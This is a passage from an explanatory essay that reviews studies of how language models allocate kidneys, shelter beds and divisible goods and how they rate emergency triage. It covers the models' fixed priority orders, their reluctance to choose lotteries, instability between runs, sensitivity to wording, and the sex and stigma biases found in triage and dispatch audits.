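(Patients in the first and third rows don't drink.) For GPT-4o, a second dependent outweighed an extra daily drink, but two dependents never outweighed a 14-year age difference. The opposite was true for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each of these rankings is a kind of policy, and a hospital would adopt one just by choosing a supplier.

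### When one fact overrides the rest

A second experiment tested how models combine several facts. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The researchers compared the choices made by 289 people with those from 30 runs of each model, and ranked the eight kinds by how often each was chosen.

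Both DeepSeek models ranked all four younger patients above all four older ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B ranked all four light drinkers above all four heavy ones. This is called lexicographic ordering because, as in a dictionary, the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose two equally healthy patients need the same kidney, a 30-year-old who has five drinks a day and a 70-year-old who hardly drinks. Based on these rankings, a hospital using DeepSeek would give it to the younger patient, while one using Llama would give it to the older.

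People were more flexible. They usually put age first but could still choose the older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

A strict order, in which one consideration always outweighs another, isn't necessarily a mistake; the shelter rule that always puts high need first is an example. But the people who write such a rule can debate whether the order should be strict, whereas nobody debated whether Llama should always give drinking more weight than age.

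In a third experiment, the patients also differed in factors such as criminal record, waiting time and how many years they would gain from a transplant. Models and people nearly always agreed when one patient was better on every count. When each patient was better on some counts, most models often chose against the human majority. They gave more weight to years gained and to how many hours a week the patient could work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. Weighing working hours is uncomfortably close to the Seattle dialysis committee's judgments of social worth.

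### Disagreement and coin flips

Different people often choose different patients in the same scenario. Dickerson and colleagues measured the share of answers that differed from the most common choice within each group of respondents. This share was 17.3% among people, and among the models it ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures measure how much answers vary, so a model could score 0% even if its choices differed from people's in every scenario.

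Consistency is desirable in a fixed rule, but it also means a small difference can decide every case. GPT-4o always chose a 32-year-old who didn't drink over another 32-year-old who had one drink a day. Given 100 such pairs, GPT-4o would send all 100 kidneys to the non-drinkers, while a lottery would send about 50 to each group.

The researchers then added the option "Flip a coin" to the main test. People chose it in most scenarios, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but still much less often than people.

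The wording of the option made little difference overall. The models still nearly always picked a patient when the researchers replaced the coin-flip option with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney" or "Both patients are too similar". They also rarely chose "I need more information", though a shelter would want that answer from a model that hasn't yet been told about C's sister.

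Forced choices made people look more certain than they were, but these models' responses changed very little when they were not forced to choose. An operator who wants near-ties settled by lottery will probably have to program one, for example with ordinary code that draws lots whenever two scores are within a set margin.

### Training on people's choices

A developer who dislikes a model's default priorities can try to remove them through training. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small open models on the decisions of 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They used each person's first 30 decisions for training, 3,960 in all, and the other ten for testing.

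Qwen-3-14B improved most, predicting 58% of the decisions correctly before training and 77% afterwards. Since people disagree with one another, no model that sees only the patients' details could reach 100%. A short decision tree scored 78% on the same data. For copying these people's choices between patients described by three numbers, the language model has no advantage over the tree, which anyone can read.

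When the data included coin flips, Qwen-3-14B's score rose from 45% to 66%. The trained models also began to choose the coin, which none of them had done before. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a decision, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because the same two patients can make one person hesitate and not another, and the models had no information about who was deciding.

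A further test gave eight larger models 20 decisions by one person in the prompt and asked them to predict that person's next 20. Compared with giving no examples, this changed the models' accuracy by between −6 and +6 percentage points. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy, so the examples contained enough information to predict the person's choices, but the models failed to use it. Two of the three models in Kohane's experiment similarly failed to learn a clinician's priorities from examples.

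### Whether lay majorities are the right standard

Most of these comparisons treat a model as misaligned when its choices differ from those of ordinary people. This standard has some appeal because kidneys and shelter beds are public resources, and nobody deliberately chose the model's default priorities. If most people would give a kidney to the parent of two, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gives it to the other patient, someone should have to explain why.

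Majority opinion is less convincing as a target for training. In the four-good problem, the most popular answer left all three people worse off than the second most popular one. In the kidney scenarios, people favoured patients with children, as the Seattle committee did. The survey by Krütli and colleagues found that doctors and the public disagree about which principles are fair, so a model that agrees with one group will sometimes disagree with the other. The kidney respondents came mainly from Western, educated and wealthy populations, and judged brief descriptions that left out medical details such as tissue compatibility. Lay opinion is better used to identify which of a model's defaults need to be justified.

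Dickerson and colleagues also reject majority agreement as the only test. They want models to reflect the range of reasonable views and to show uncertainty where people do. This is hard to put into practice. Suppose 80% of people would choose patient A and 20% patient B. A model that always chooses A ignores the minority, but one that chooses B a fifth of the time turns a disagreement about principles into a weighted lottery that none of the respondents asked for.

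The researchers suggest showing staff several plausible choices and how often each one comes up. This keeps the disagreement visible and leaves the decision to a person. But busy staff may just take the choice with the highest percentage, as many did with the VI-SPDAT score.

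## Whether the order survives a second run or a new wording

Showing staff how often a model makes each choice helps only if the percentages would be about the same next week. The shelter's model might put B first today and C first when the shelter runs the same prompt again, and another company's model might choose A. The order might also change if somebody reworded the instructions without changing the facts about A, B and C.

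If a model's order changes between runs, chance decides who gets the resource, and nobody has disclosed this. Different models can also disagree, which leaves the decision to whoever buys the software. The order can also change under reframing, which means changing the wording, format, role or setting of a task while keeping the relevant facts the same. The person who writes the prompt then partly decides who gets the resource. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model that always picks the first name on a list will make the same choice on every run, but re-sorting the list can change that choice.

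### Turning pairwise choices into a ranking

Pokharel and colleagues wanted full rankings of several hundred households in St. Louis. Models are unreliable at ordering long lists directly, so the researchers had them compare two households at a time and combined the answers with a method called Rank Centrality.

Suppose a model compares three households, K, L and M, ten times per pair, and then does it all again.

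| Pair | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| K and L | K wins 8, L wins 2 | K wins 4, L wins 6 |
| K and M | K wins 9, M wins 1 | K wins 9, M wins 1 |
| L and M | L wins 6, M wins 4 | L wins 6, M wins 4 |

The method imagines a visitor who keeps moving from one household to another that has beaten it. In the first run, K lost twice to L and once to M, so the visitor leaves K for L two thirds of the time and for M one third of the time. A household's score is the share of time the visitor spends there in the long run:

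$$s_i = \sum_{j \neq i} s_j\,\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_k w_{kj}}$$

Here s is the score and w_ij is the share of comparisons between households i and j that i won. In the first run, K scores 0.39, L 0.36 and M 0.25, so K comes first. In the second, K scores 0.35, L 0.40 and M 0.25, so L comes first, although only four of the 30 answers changed.

K's and L's scores are closer together than their win counts. In the first run, K won 17 of its 20 comparisons and L won only 8. The method, as Pokharel and colleagues describe it, discards part of that lead because the visitor always moves on from K, however rarely K loses. In the second run, K came second even though it won more comparisons than L, 13 to 12.

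### Two runs on the same St. Louis households

The researchers used vulnerability questionnaires from 2021 to 2024, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep the answers confidential, they used only models they could run on their own machines: an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Each run compared a random 40% of the possible pairs, or about 21,000 pairs for the single adults. They ran the procedure twice with each model and compared the results using Spearman's rank correlation.

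| Group | Llama's two runs | DeepSeek's two runs | Each Llama run and VI-SPDAT | Each DeepSeek run and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Suppose there are 32 beds for the 325 single adults. With a correlation of 0.25 between the two rankings, about six of the 32 people who got a bed on the first run would also get one on the second, assuming the rankings are related roughly as two bell-curve variables would be. If the second ranking were random, about three would. At 0.48, the highest correlation in the table, about ten would keep their beds.

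Sampling only 40% of the pairs probably isn't the main reason. Each single adult took part in about 130 comparisons per run, enough for win counts to put most people close to the right place if a model had firm preferences. The scoring method may have added some noise, as it did for K and L.

The models also seem to have relied on different facts each time. The researchers checked which questionnaire answers best explained each ranking. Living in a car counted slightly in one direction in Llama's first ranking of families and much more in the opposite direction in its second. Questions that people had left unanswered also affected the order.

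Agreement with the official scores was close to zero, and slightly negative for Llama. Correlations with a second local score, for medical frailty, were also low, between −0.03 and 0.16. This is weaker evidence against the models than the disagreement between runs. The prompt asked which household should get transitional housing, while the VI-SPDAT measures vulnerability, so a model that favoured greatest benefit could legitimately give answers that differ from the official scores. But that wouldn't explain why its answers changed between runs.

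Pokharel and colleagues then checked which rankings predicted who actually received intensive housing help. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT ranked someone who got help above someone who didn't about 69% of the time. Both of Llama's rankings did so 62% of the time, and DeepSeek's did so 51% to 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. For families and young people, no ranking exceeded 57%. Only 68 single adults got this help, and the margins of error for Llama and the VI-SPDAT overlap, so the study doesn't establish that Llama was the worse predictor. Oddly, Llama did this well even though its rankings ran against the official score. They evidently contained some information about who got housing, though that also depended on which units were free.

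These results are worrying for anyone planning to use a small model to run a shelter queue. They are weaker evidence about larger models, because the study used only two models to rank households, both from 2023 or 2024, and ran each one twice.

### Larger models and the people they were compared with

For a simpler test on larger models, Pokharel and colleagues reused an experiment first run on people. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) showed 458 online participants ten pairs of households based on St. Louis records and asked which household in each pair should get transitional housing. Some participants also saw each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again. The researchers called a choice vulnerability-oriented if it favoured the household at higher risk and outcome-oriented if it favoured the one at lower risk.

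People disagreed about the principle but were mostly consistent in applying it. Of 179 participants with no stated goal, 94 were outcome-oriented and 67 vulnerability-oriented. Reframing affected some of them, too. About a third of people switched from vulnerability to outcomes after an exercise in predicting outcomes. Kube's 2022 dissertation also found that people who already favoured outcomes chose the more vulnerable household significantly less often once they saw the risk predictions.

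Pokharel and colleagues gave the same ten pairs of households to eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked about each pair ten times. When the models saw only the households' details, their answers for each pair were fairly stable, but they favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others. A shelter using such a model might therefore get much the same list every time without being able to identify the principle behind it.

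When the models were given only the risk predictions, each consistently followed a principle. Seven favoured the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the higher-risk one in 94% of its choices. Asking the models to predict the outcome before choosing made little difference, so they didn't show the human tendency to switch.

The larger models were much more consistent between runs than the two small ones. But their task was also easier, since they received a short table for each household instead of answers to dozens of questions. Running a large model on the full questionnaires would show whether model size or the easier task made the difference.

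### New settings and a new layout

Another kind of test keeps the numbers the same and changes how the prompt presents them. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods fairly. They generated large sets of problems, typically with five recipients and 15 goods, and described the goods as objects for people, heirlooms for siblings after a parent's death, or machines for teams in a company.

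The setting made little difference, which is mildly reassuring because nothing relevant had changed. But the descriptions were only about a line long, and a real inheritance would come with details, such as an old quarrel between the siblings, that could reasonably affect the division.

Regrouping the preferences changed the allocations a little. Suppose person 1 values three goods at 9, 8 and 7, and person 2 values them at 6, 5 and 1. A prompt can list these values person by person, or good by good as 9 and 6, 8 and 5, and 7 and 1. The second layout makes it easy to see that person 1 values every good more. Giving person 1 all three goods produces the largest total value, 24, but leaves person 2 with nothing.

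If person 2 gets the second good instead, the total falls to 21. Person 2 still envies person 1, whose share is worth 7 to person 2, compared with 5 for their own. But removing one good, worth 6, from person 1's share would end the envy. Economists call such an allocation envy-free up to one good. This standard is useful because some allocation always meets it, whereas a completely envy-free allocation may not exist.

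All three models came closer to the largest total when the prompt listed values good by good. *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier version of the study, attributes this to how easy it is to look up the highest value in that layout. That can't fully explain the results, since Claude and Gemini also became slightly fairer while GPT-4o became slightly less fair. The effects were small, and in the earlier version they were much weaker on real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods. Still, an ordinary division algorithm would return the same result for either layout.

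Removing the word "fair" had a larger effect. Cookson and colleagues told the models to find an allocation that was envy-free up to one good, but the models fell further short of this goal when it conflicted with a high total value. The researchers then posed the same task as a mathematics problem, with no mention of fairness or of allocating goods. GPT-4o and Gemini no longer fell short in the cases where the two conflicted, although Claude still favoured the total. The researchers think the models had been mixing the stated goal with their own ideas about fairness because of the word.

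### Asking the recipient

The models in those tests divided the goods, but in *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) the model receives a share. In the standard version, it is one of four pirates who have found ten treasures, and the prompt states how much it values each treasure. The researchers matched every model's questions to those that 150 people had answered, ten per person.

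The shares met one of seven conditions. Two were extremes: a "large" share was worth at least half the total, and a "small" one fell just below a minimum that the recipient could have guaranteed. Another two were the standards already described, envy-free and envy-free up to one good. The other three were:

- **Proportional:** each pirate gets at least a quarter of the total, by their own valuation.
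- **Proportional up to one good:** adding one more item would bring the share up to a quarter.
- **Maximin share:** the share is worth at least as much as the pirate could guarantee by sorting the treasure into four piles and taking the worst.

Han and colleagues also asked the model about its share in five ways. In one, the model saw only its own share and had to say whether it was acceptable. In the other four, it saw everyone's share. Two of these asked whether its share was acceptable, and two asked whether it wanted to swap with another pirate. In one of each pair, the model also learned how the other pirates valued the shares. Refusing to swap counted as accepting the share.

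The seven main models gave the same answer as the matched person between 55% of the time (DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model) and 67% of the time (Phi-4, a small Microsoft model). No model could have reached 100%, because different people gave different answers to the same question. The next table shows where models, including GPT-5.6-Terra (a 2026 OpenAI model), differed from people.

| Condition met | People who accepted | GPT-5.6-Terra | DeepSeek-70B |
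|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 100% | 82% |
| Proportional | 66% | 47% | 58% |
| Proportional up to one good | 48% | 1% | 42% |
| Maximin share | 46% | 1% | 42% |
| Envy-free up to one good | 39% | 4% | 34% |

GPT-5.6-Terra behaved almost like a fixed rule, which makes it predictable. But it would reject many compromises that people accept about half the time, and one of those compromises is necessary when no perfectly fair division exists.

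### When the question supplies the standard

Changing the question changed people's answers more than it changed GPT-5.6-Terra's. People found their share acceptable 73% of the time but declined to swap only 31% of the time. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the figures were 30% and 26%. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure rose from 25% to 46%. The two questions differ in more than wording, because someone can find a share acceptable and still want a better one. But an operator measuring fairness will get different results depending on which question they ask.

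Han and colleagues also studied the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4. When these models saw only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When offered a swap, they mostly considered their own gain. When asked whether the share was acceptable and given the other pirates' values, they mostly checked for envy. However, they recognised envy-free allocations as such whatever the question.

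Another language model labelled the 4,500 pieces of reasoning, so the labels are approximate, although a second labelling model mostly agreed. Written reasoning may also leave out what actually determined an answer. But the pattern fits the models' choices, and it suggests that asking "is this acceptable?" or "who should swap?" can set a fairness standard nobody meant to choose.

Changing the pirates to siblings, competitors or refugees left the general pattern intact, but some individual results changed a lot. When Phi-4 saw only its own share, it always accepted a proportional share of treasure but accepted only 27% of proportional shares of disaster relief. Gemini 2.5 Flash's approval of maximin shares, by contrast, rose from 7% to 43%. An average over many models and conditions can hide such changes, which would matter to a relief agency because it would be using only one model.

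The researchers trained two models on 1,190 of the human answers. Phi-4 scored better on questions about whether a share was acceptable, but only because it began answering "yes" every time. On swap questions, Phi-4 didn't improve and Google's Gemma 3 lost more than 40% of its accuracy. A model that always says "yes" is very stable, so models shouldn't be judged by stability alone.

### Tolerant when dividing, strict when receiving

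Models appear to tolerate envy in one study but not in the other. On the problems set by Cookson and colleagues, the three models reached 92% to 94% of the largest possible total on average, but scored only 17% to 36% on a measure of envy-freeness up to one good, where a standard algorithm scored 100%. In the other study, most models acting as recipients rejected nearly every share that left them envious.

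This is probably partly because checking an allocation is easier than searching for one. The pirate prompt includes the value to the model of its own share (say, 58) and of another pirate's (say, 93), so the model can find envy by comparing two numbers. There are about 30 billion ways to divide 15 goods among five people, so a model may take the shortcut of giving each good to whoever values it most. In Hosseini and Khanna's much smaller problems, models proposed envy-free allocations more often than people did.

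The role also changes whose interests the question is about. A recipient is told about its own share, while a divider has no share and must satisfy several people. In the swap test where models knew everyone's values, they took more than 80% of the available swaps that left both sides at least as well off, while people took fewer than half. Most of the models never gave up value to help another pirate, though a substantial fraction of people did.

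These explanations don't require a model to hold contradictory views about envy. A direct test would have a model divide the goods, then show it one of the resulting shares in a new conversation and ask whether that share is acceptable. If the model rejects shares it assigned, an agency would have to decide which standard to follow before using one prompt to allocate beds and another to check the allocation.

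### Blame, lotteries and the rest of the conversation

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) reports the most extensive test on recent models. In it, two patients need the same kidney transplant. Patient A has no unhealthy history. Patient B smoked, drank heavily or abused drugs, but has stopped and now has the same prospects as A. The respondent can choose A, choose B or decide randomly. The researchers tested 12 models, most of them from 2026, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations with ten separate sessions each.

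In a related test, people and models both rated B's responsibility for the unhealthy behaviour 4.4 out of 5 on average. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to A, while the models decided randomly 82.6% of the time. The models also rated using B's behaviour to decide as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 among people.

The earlier kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the patients, who in that study differed in ways a model could treat as legitimate reasons for choosing, such as age and dependents. That explanation is plausible, but some of the pairs differed only in drinking, and GPT-4o always chose the non-drinker over someone who had one drink a day. The newer prompt also rules out any medical advantage for A, and most of the models are newer, so it is hard to tell how much each change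 contributed.

The preference for a lottery survived most changes in wording. On five of the models, the researchers replaced "decide randomly" with other labels:

| Third option | How often models chose it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

The rest of the conversation had more effect. In the main test, a model worked through many scenarios and questions in each session. When the researchers asked the allocation question alone, in a fresh conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. An agency could create the same difference by accident if one office processed a day's applications in a single long chat while another opened a new chat for each.

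The configurations also differed. Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to A and never chose a lottery. GPT-5.4-mini chose B about a fifth of the time. Turning on extended reasoning in DeepSeek-V4-Pro cut its choices of A from 33% to 2%.

For these models, the result of a stability test depends on what the test compares. Suppose a model's answer is "decide randomly" on every run, and the hospital then tosses a coin. The rule is stable, but the kidney will go to a different patient about half the time. A test that compared only who got the kidney would score this model the same as one that picked patients erratically with no rule.

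### The order of the options

The lottery was listed third, after A and B, in all four wordings, so the test can't rule out a tendency to choose the last option. That tendency is unlikely to be the full explanation, given the models' fairness ratings and their reasoning, which usually mentioned B's responsibility and then cited equal treatment. But listing the lottery first would have been an easy way to check.

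Patient A, who had no unhealthy history, also always came before Patient B. Pokharel and colleagues don't describe asking about each pair of St. Louis households in both orders, as Gatto and colleagues did with patients' messages. If a model tends to favour the household it reads first, and the files stay in the same order, two runs will agree more. So this tendency can't easily explain the low correlations in St. Louis, and may even have raised them.

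Asking about each pair in both orders would double the number of comparisons, but a shelter that uses only one order can't tell how much the order of the files affects the model's choice.

### How much variation is acceptable

People vary too, so perfect consistency is too strict a standard for a model. Participants in the homelessness experiment split between two principles, and people's answers about the pirate treasure depended heavily on the question. Hosseini and colleagues also cite research in which people's judgments about kidneys were unstable. The most useful comparison would have several caseworkers rank the same files twice, a month apart, and have a model do the same. If each caseworker's two rankings correlated at only 0.3, a model whose rankings correlated at 0.5 would be more consistent than the caseworkers.

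Variation between runs can be reduced by averaging. If the errors in different runs are independent, a standard formula from test theory gives the expected correlation between two averages of k runs each:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Starting from 0.25, as with Llama's rankings of single adults, reaching 0.9 requires averaging 27 runs, or about 570,000 comparisons at 21,000 per run. This is feasible with a small model, but the average would still contain any preference that all the runs share, including one for whichever household comes first.

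An operator can also fix the model's settings so that it nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. This stops people from gaining by asking again. Otherwise, a requester near the cut-off with a 20% chance of a bed on each run would have a 67% chance over five attempts, and people with a persistent caseworker would make more attempts. Fixed settings don't make the order less arbitrary, though, because they only preserve the result of one run.

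Using the variation to find near-ties would be more honest. Suppose a shelter has 32 beds and runs its model ten times. Twenty people make the top 32 every time, and another 40 do so only sometimes. The shelter could give beds to the 20 and openly draw lots among the 40 for the remaining 12. This would use the model's ranking only where it is consistent across runs. With the St. Louis models, the group that makes the cut every time would probably be very small, and the shelter ought to know that before relying on them.

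Changes in wording need stricter treatment than random variation between runs, because somebody chooses the wording and could pick a version that favours their own clients. The shelter should settle the wording before anyone sees the results, then test a few equivalent versions with the households listed in a different order. Anyone who gets a bed under some versions but not others should also go into the draw.

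## Whether irrelevant details move people in the queue

A shelter that has settled its wording can still treat people unequally, because the files contain details that shouldn't matter. B's file gives a first name, and A's mentions a stay in a psychiatric ward ten years ago. If one of these details moves someone down the list, you can't tell from the list alone, because the files always differ in other ways that could explain the order.

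Paired cases avoid this problem by keeping everything else the same. Suppose an auditor makes two versions of each of 1,000 files, with a woman's name in one and a man's in the other, and the model rates 120 of the pairs differently. The model might also rate 120 of the 1,000 files differently when it reads exactly the same text twice, so this result alone doesn't show that sex affects 12% of ratings.

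The auditor therefore also has to run some identical pairs and check which way the differences go. If the woman is placed lower in 60 of the 120 differing pairs and the man in the other 60, the names may have had no effect, or effects that cancel out. If the split is 82 to 38, the names almost certainly matter, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about once in 10,000 audits.

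### Sex and urgency in emergency departments

The figures in that example are close to those Young and Matthews (2026) found for DeepSeek-V3.1 in *EQUITRIAGE*. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston emergency department, changing the patient's sex and first name within each pair. Five models rated each version on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

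They also ran every pair with the name, age and sex removed. The two texts in each pair are then identical, so any difference between their ratings is due to chance.

| Model | Ratings differed, sex and name changed | Ratings differed, identical texts | Times the woman was less urgent for each time the man was | Net gap per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 against women |
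| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 against women |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 against women |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.5 against men |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 1.8 against men |

(The last column follows from the first and third columns of figures. The gaps for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral are small enough to be chance.)

Young and Matthews count any rate above 5% in the first column as sensitivity to gender, and present the second column as the effect of hiding the patient's details. But hiding those details makes the texts identical, so the second column also measures noise. Mistral's ratings varied just as much between identical texts, so its 12.7% rate is not evidence of bias. DeepSeek's rate was no higher than its noise either, but its differences went against women twice as often as against men, and this imbalance disappeared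 when the texts were identical. DeepSeek's bias is therefore real, although the 12% rate alone would not have established it.

Nemotron gave different ratings to the same text most of the time, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. This check for noise is imperfect because the identical texts left out the patient's age, which may have made some ratings less stable.

Averages over all complaints don't show where the gap between women and men is largest. Among patients with chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in only 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. Gemini's gap also varied with age, from no bias against women under 45 to a ratio of 2.13 among patients aged 65 and over.

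A French audit found a smaller gap. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reproduce the triage scores that staff at Bordeaux University Hospital recorded. They then used a second model to rewrite the notes in 72,444 records with the patient's sex swapped. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to receive a less severe score. The gap was 2.2 points in American records.

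The Bordeaux model had learned to copy human decisions, so its gap may come from the staff's recorded habits rather than a language model's default behavior. The gap disappeared when the researchers retrained the model on records that didn't mention sex. They say the effects are small and don't establish harm to patients.

In the same study, changing patients' sex in only the written notes raised their urgency ratings, by 10.3 points for men rewritten as women and 12.3 points for women rewritten as men. Sex can't explain a shift that goes the same way in both cases, so something about the editing must have caused it. An auditor who had only rewritten men as women would have mistaken this effect for a large sex bias.

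### Good triage with unequal treatment

Models can sort patients fairly well and still have these preferences. Lee, Shang and colleagues studied both the sorting and the preferences in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (2025), and published a fuller version as *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026). Their best method put 40 similar past cases in the prompt. On the Boston records, its agreement with the nurses' ratings was 0.65, compared with 0.56 without examples and 0.41 for the better of two conventional statistical programs. The measure is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

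The audit used 12 versions of each patient, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories, for 2,280 cases in all. The seven models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, treated men and women differently, and the difference was larger in some racial groups than in others. An audit of sex alone or race alone could miss this. The sample was small, at about 190 patients, and the models are old.

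A hospital that tested only for accuracy would probably miss this kind of problem. Even the best method disagreed with the nurses on about a third of the Boston patients, so a bias that moves two or four patients in a hundred would be hard to detect among those disagreements.

### Asking the model to ignore sex

To try to reduce bias, Young and Matthews told the models to use only clinical signs and not to let age, gender, race or name affect the decision. In another version of the prompt, they asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows results for the two models that were biased against women. Agreement is with the original human ratings, and a ratio of 1 means no imbalance.

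| Prompt | Gemini: agreement | Gemini: ratio | DeepSeek: agreement | DeepSeek: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 1.34 | 0.54 | 2.15 |
| Told to ignore demographics | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 2.12 |
| Told to reason step by step | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.35 |
| Name, age and sex removed | 0.58 | 1.22 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The instruction helped Gemini without reducing agreement and did almost nothing for DeepSeek. It may have backfired with GPT-4.1-Nano, where the share of pairs with different ratings rose from 9.9% to 38.1% and the differences now disfavored men, with a ratio of 0.80. Mistral's share also rose, from 12.7% to 34.3%, but the differences didn't clearly favor men or women. Young and Matthews interpret both increases as greater sensitivity to gender, but they ran no identical pairs with this prompt, so Mistral's increase may be noise.

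Step-by-step reasoning made Gemini perfectly even-handed, but it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category, so its triage did little to establish who should be treated first.

Removing the details worsened Gemini's results a little and DeepSeek's more, partly because the removed details included age, which is medically relevant. Gemini's ratio of 1.22 in that row is based on fewer than 50 differing pairs and is consistent with chance. When the researchers removed the name and sex but kept the age, DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.25, which they attribute to age. But that test compared the edited record with the original, which still stated the patient's sex, so the imbalance could have come from the original.

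Such a test can reveal only so much about masking, because both versions of a pair contain the same complaint, history and medication. Any clue to the patient's background in that text affects both versions equally, so the comparison misses it. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested such clues directly, using 32 details about patients, each worded both positively and negatively, and found that they could lead to discrimination in triage decisions. Removing B's name from the shelter file may therefore not achieve much if the file also names B's church.

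### Labels that staff attach to patients

A difference between two ratings doesn't show which one was wrong. In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center addressed this by comparing models' answers with what later happened to real patients. Using records from emergency departments at Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess, they paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, although only one of them later deteriorated. Three open models had to predict which patient would get worse and choose who should go first. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), all three did well above chance before the researchers added any social or stigmatizing information.

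The researchers then added 18 kinds of details in 221,556 comparisons. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that in up to 9.4% of comparisons, describing the patient as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from the person who later got worse. A history of psychiatric emergencies had the same effect in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor description did some harm with every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm.

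Stigmatizing wording did more damage than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the examples UT Southwestern gives don't isolate wording. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describe patients in different medical situations, and a doctor would want to know which was true. The same goes for "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" and "17 visits in the past 12 months". A stricter test would have stated the same fact in both neutral and stigmatizing wording.

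As Alexander describes the design, the label went into the record of the patient who deteriorated, so it could do harm only by lowering that patient's priority. This is good evidence that a label can move a very sick person back in the queue. To find out whether visit history is useful on average, researchers would also have to add the same label to patients who stayed well and count how often it improved the choice.

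### Emergency calls to the police

An irrelevant detail can influence a model's decision more when the relevant facts don't settle it. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, using 15 pairs of emergency calls in English and Mandarin. Eleven models assigned each call one of five priority levels. Each model rated each version 30 times, with varied opening and closing phrases, for a total of 19,800 answers.

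In the six pairs that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing, the average shift was 0.015 of a level, whoever the suspect was. In the other nine, which included loitering and an abandoned bag, it was 0.207. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these nine. Some of the larger average may be noise, because it ignores the direction of each shift, so random shifts can't cancel out.

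Several effects had a clear direction, but not always the one stereotypes would predict. In a call about a man who left a bag in the subway, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority by 0.385 of a level in English. The same kind of cue lowered the priority of a call about a man loitering near a monument, mostly because of a few models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered that call by 1.67 levels in English and two levels in Mandarin. Calls about someone being followed home got a higher priority when the victim was a woman, and a lower one in English when the caller described the follower as a Black man.

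The people in this queue are the callers. A model that lowers a call's priority to avoid prejudice against a Black suspect makes a frightened caller, who may also be Black, wait longer for help.

Language also changed the results. In Mandarin, the average effect of gender was about twice as large as in English, and the effect of race was about half as large. A city that tested its system only in English wouldn't know how the system treats its Mandarin speakers.

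### Choosing between people outside medicine

Emergency scales allow two patients to receive the same rating, but other audits make the model choose one candidate over another. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) gave 20 models pairs of candidates for benefits such as promotions, mortgages and university places. Rozado used each pair of documents twice, with the gender labels swapped. Across 23,983 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, but the difference was not significant in the two medical scenarios, an organ transplant and a triage decision. For unwelcome outcomes such as eviction or dismissal, the models chose men 51.3% of the time.

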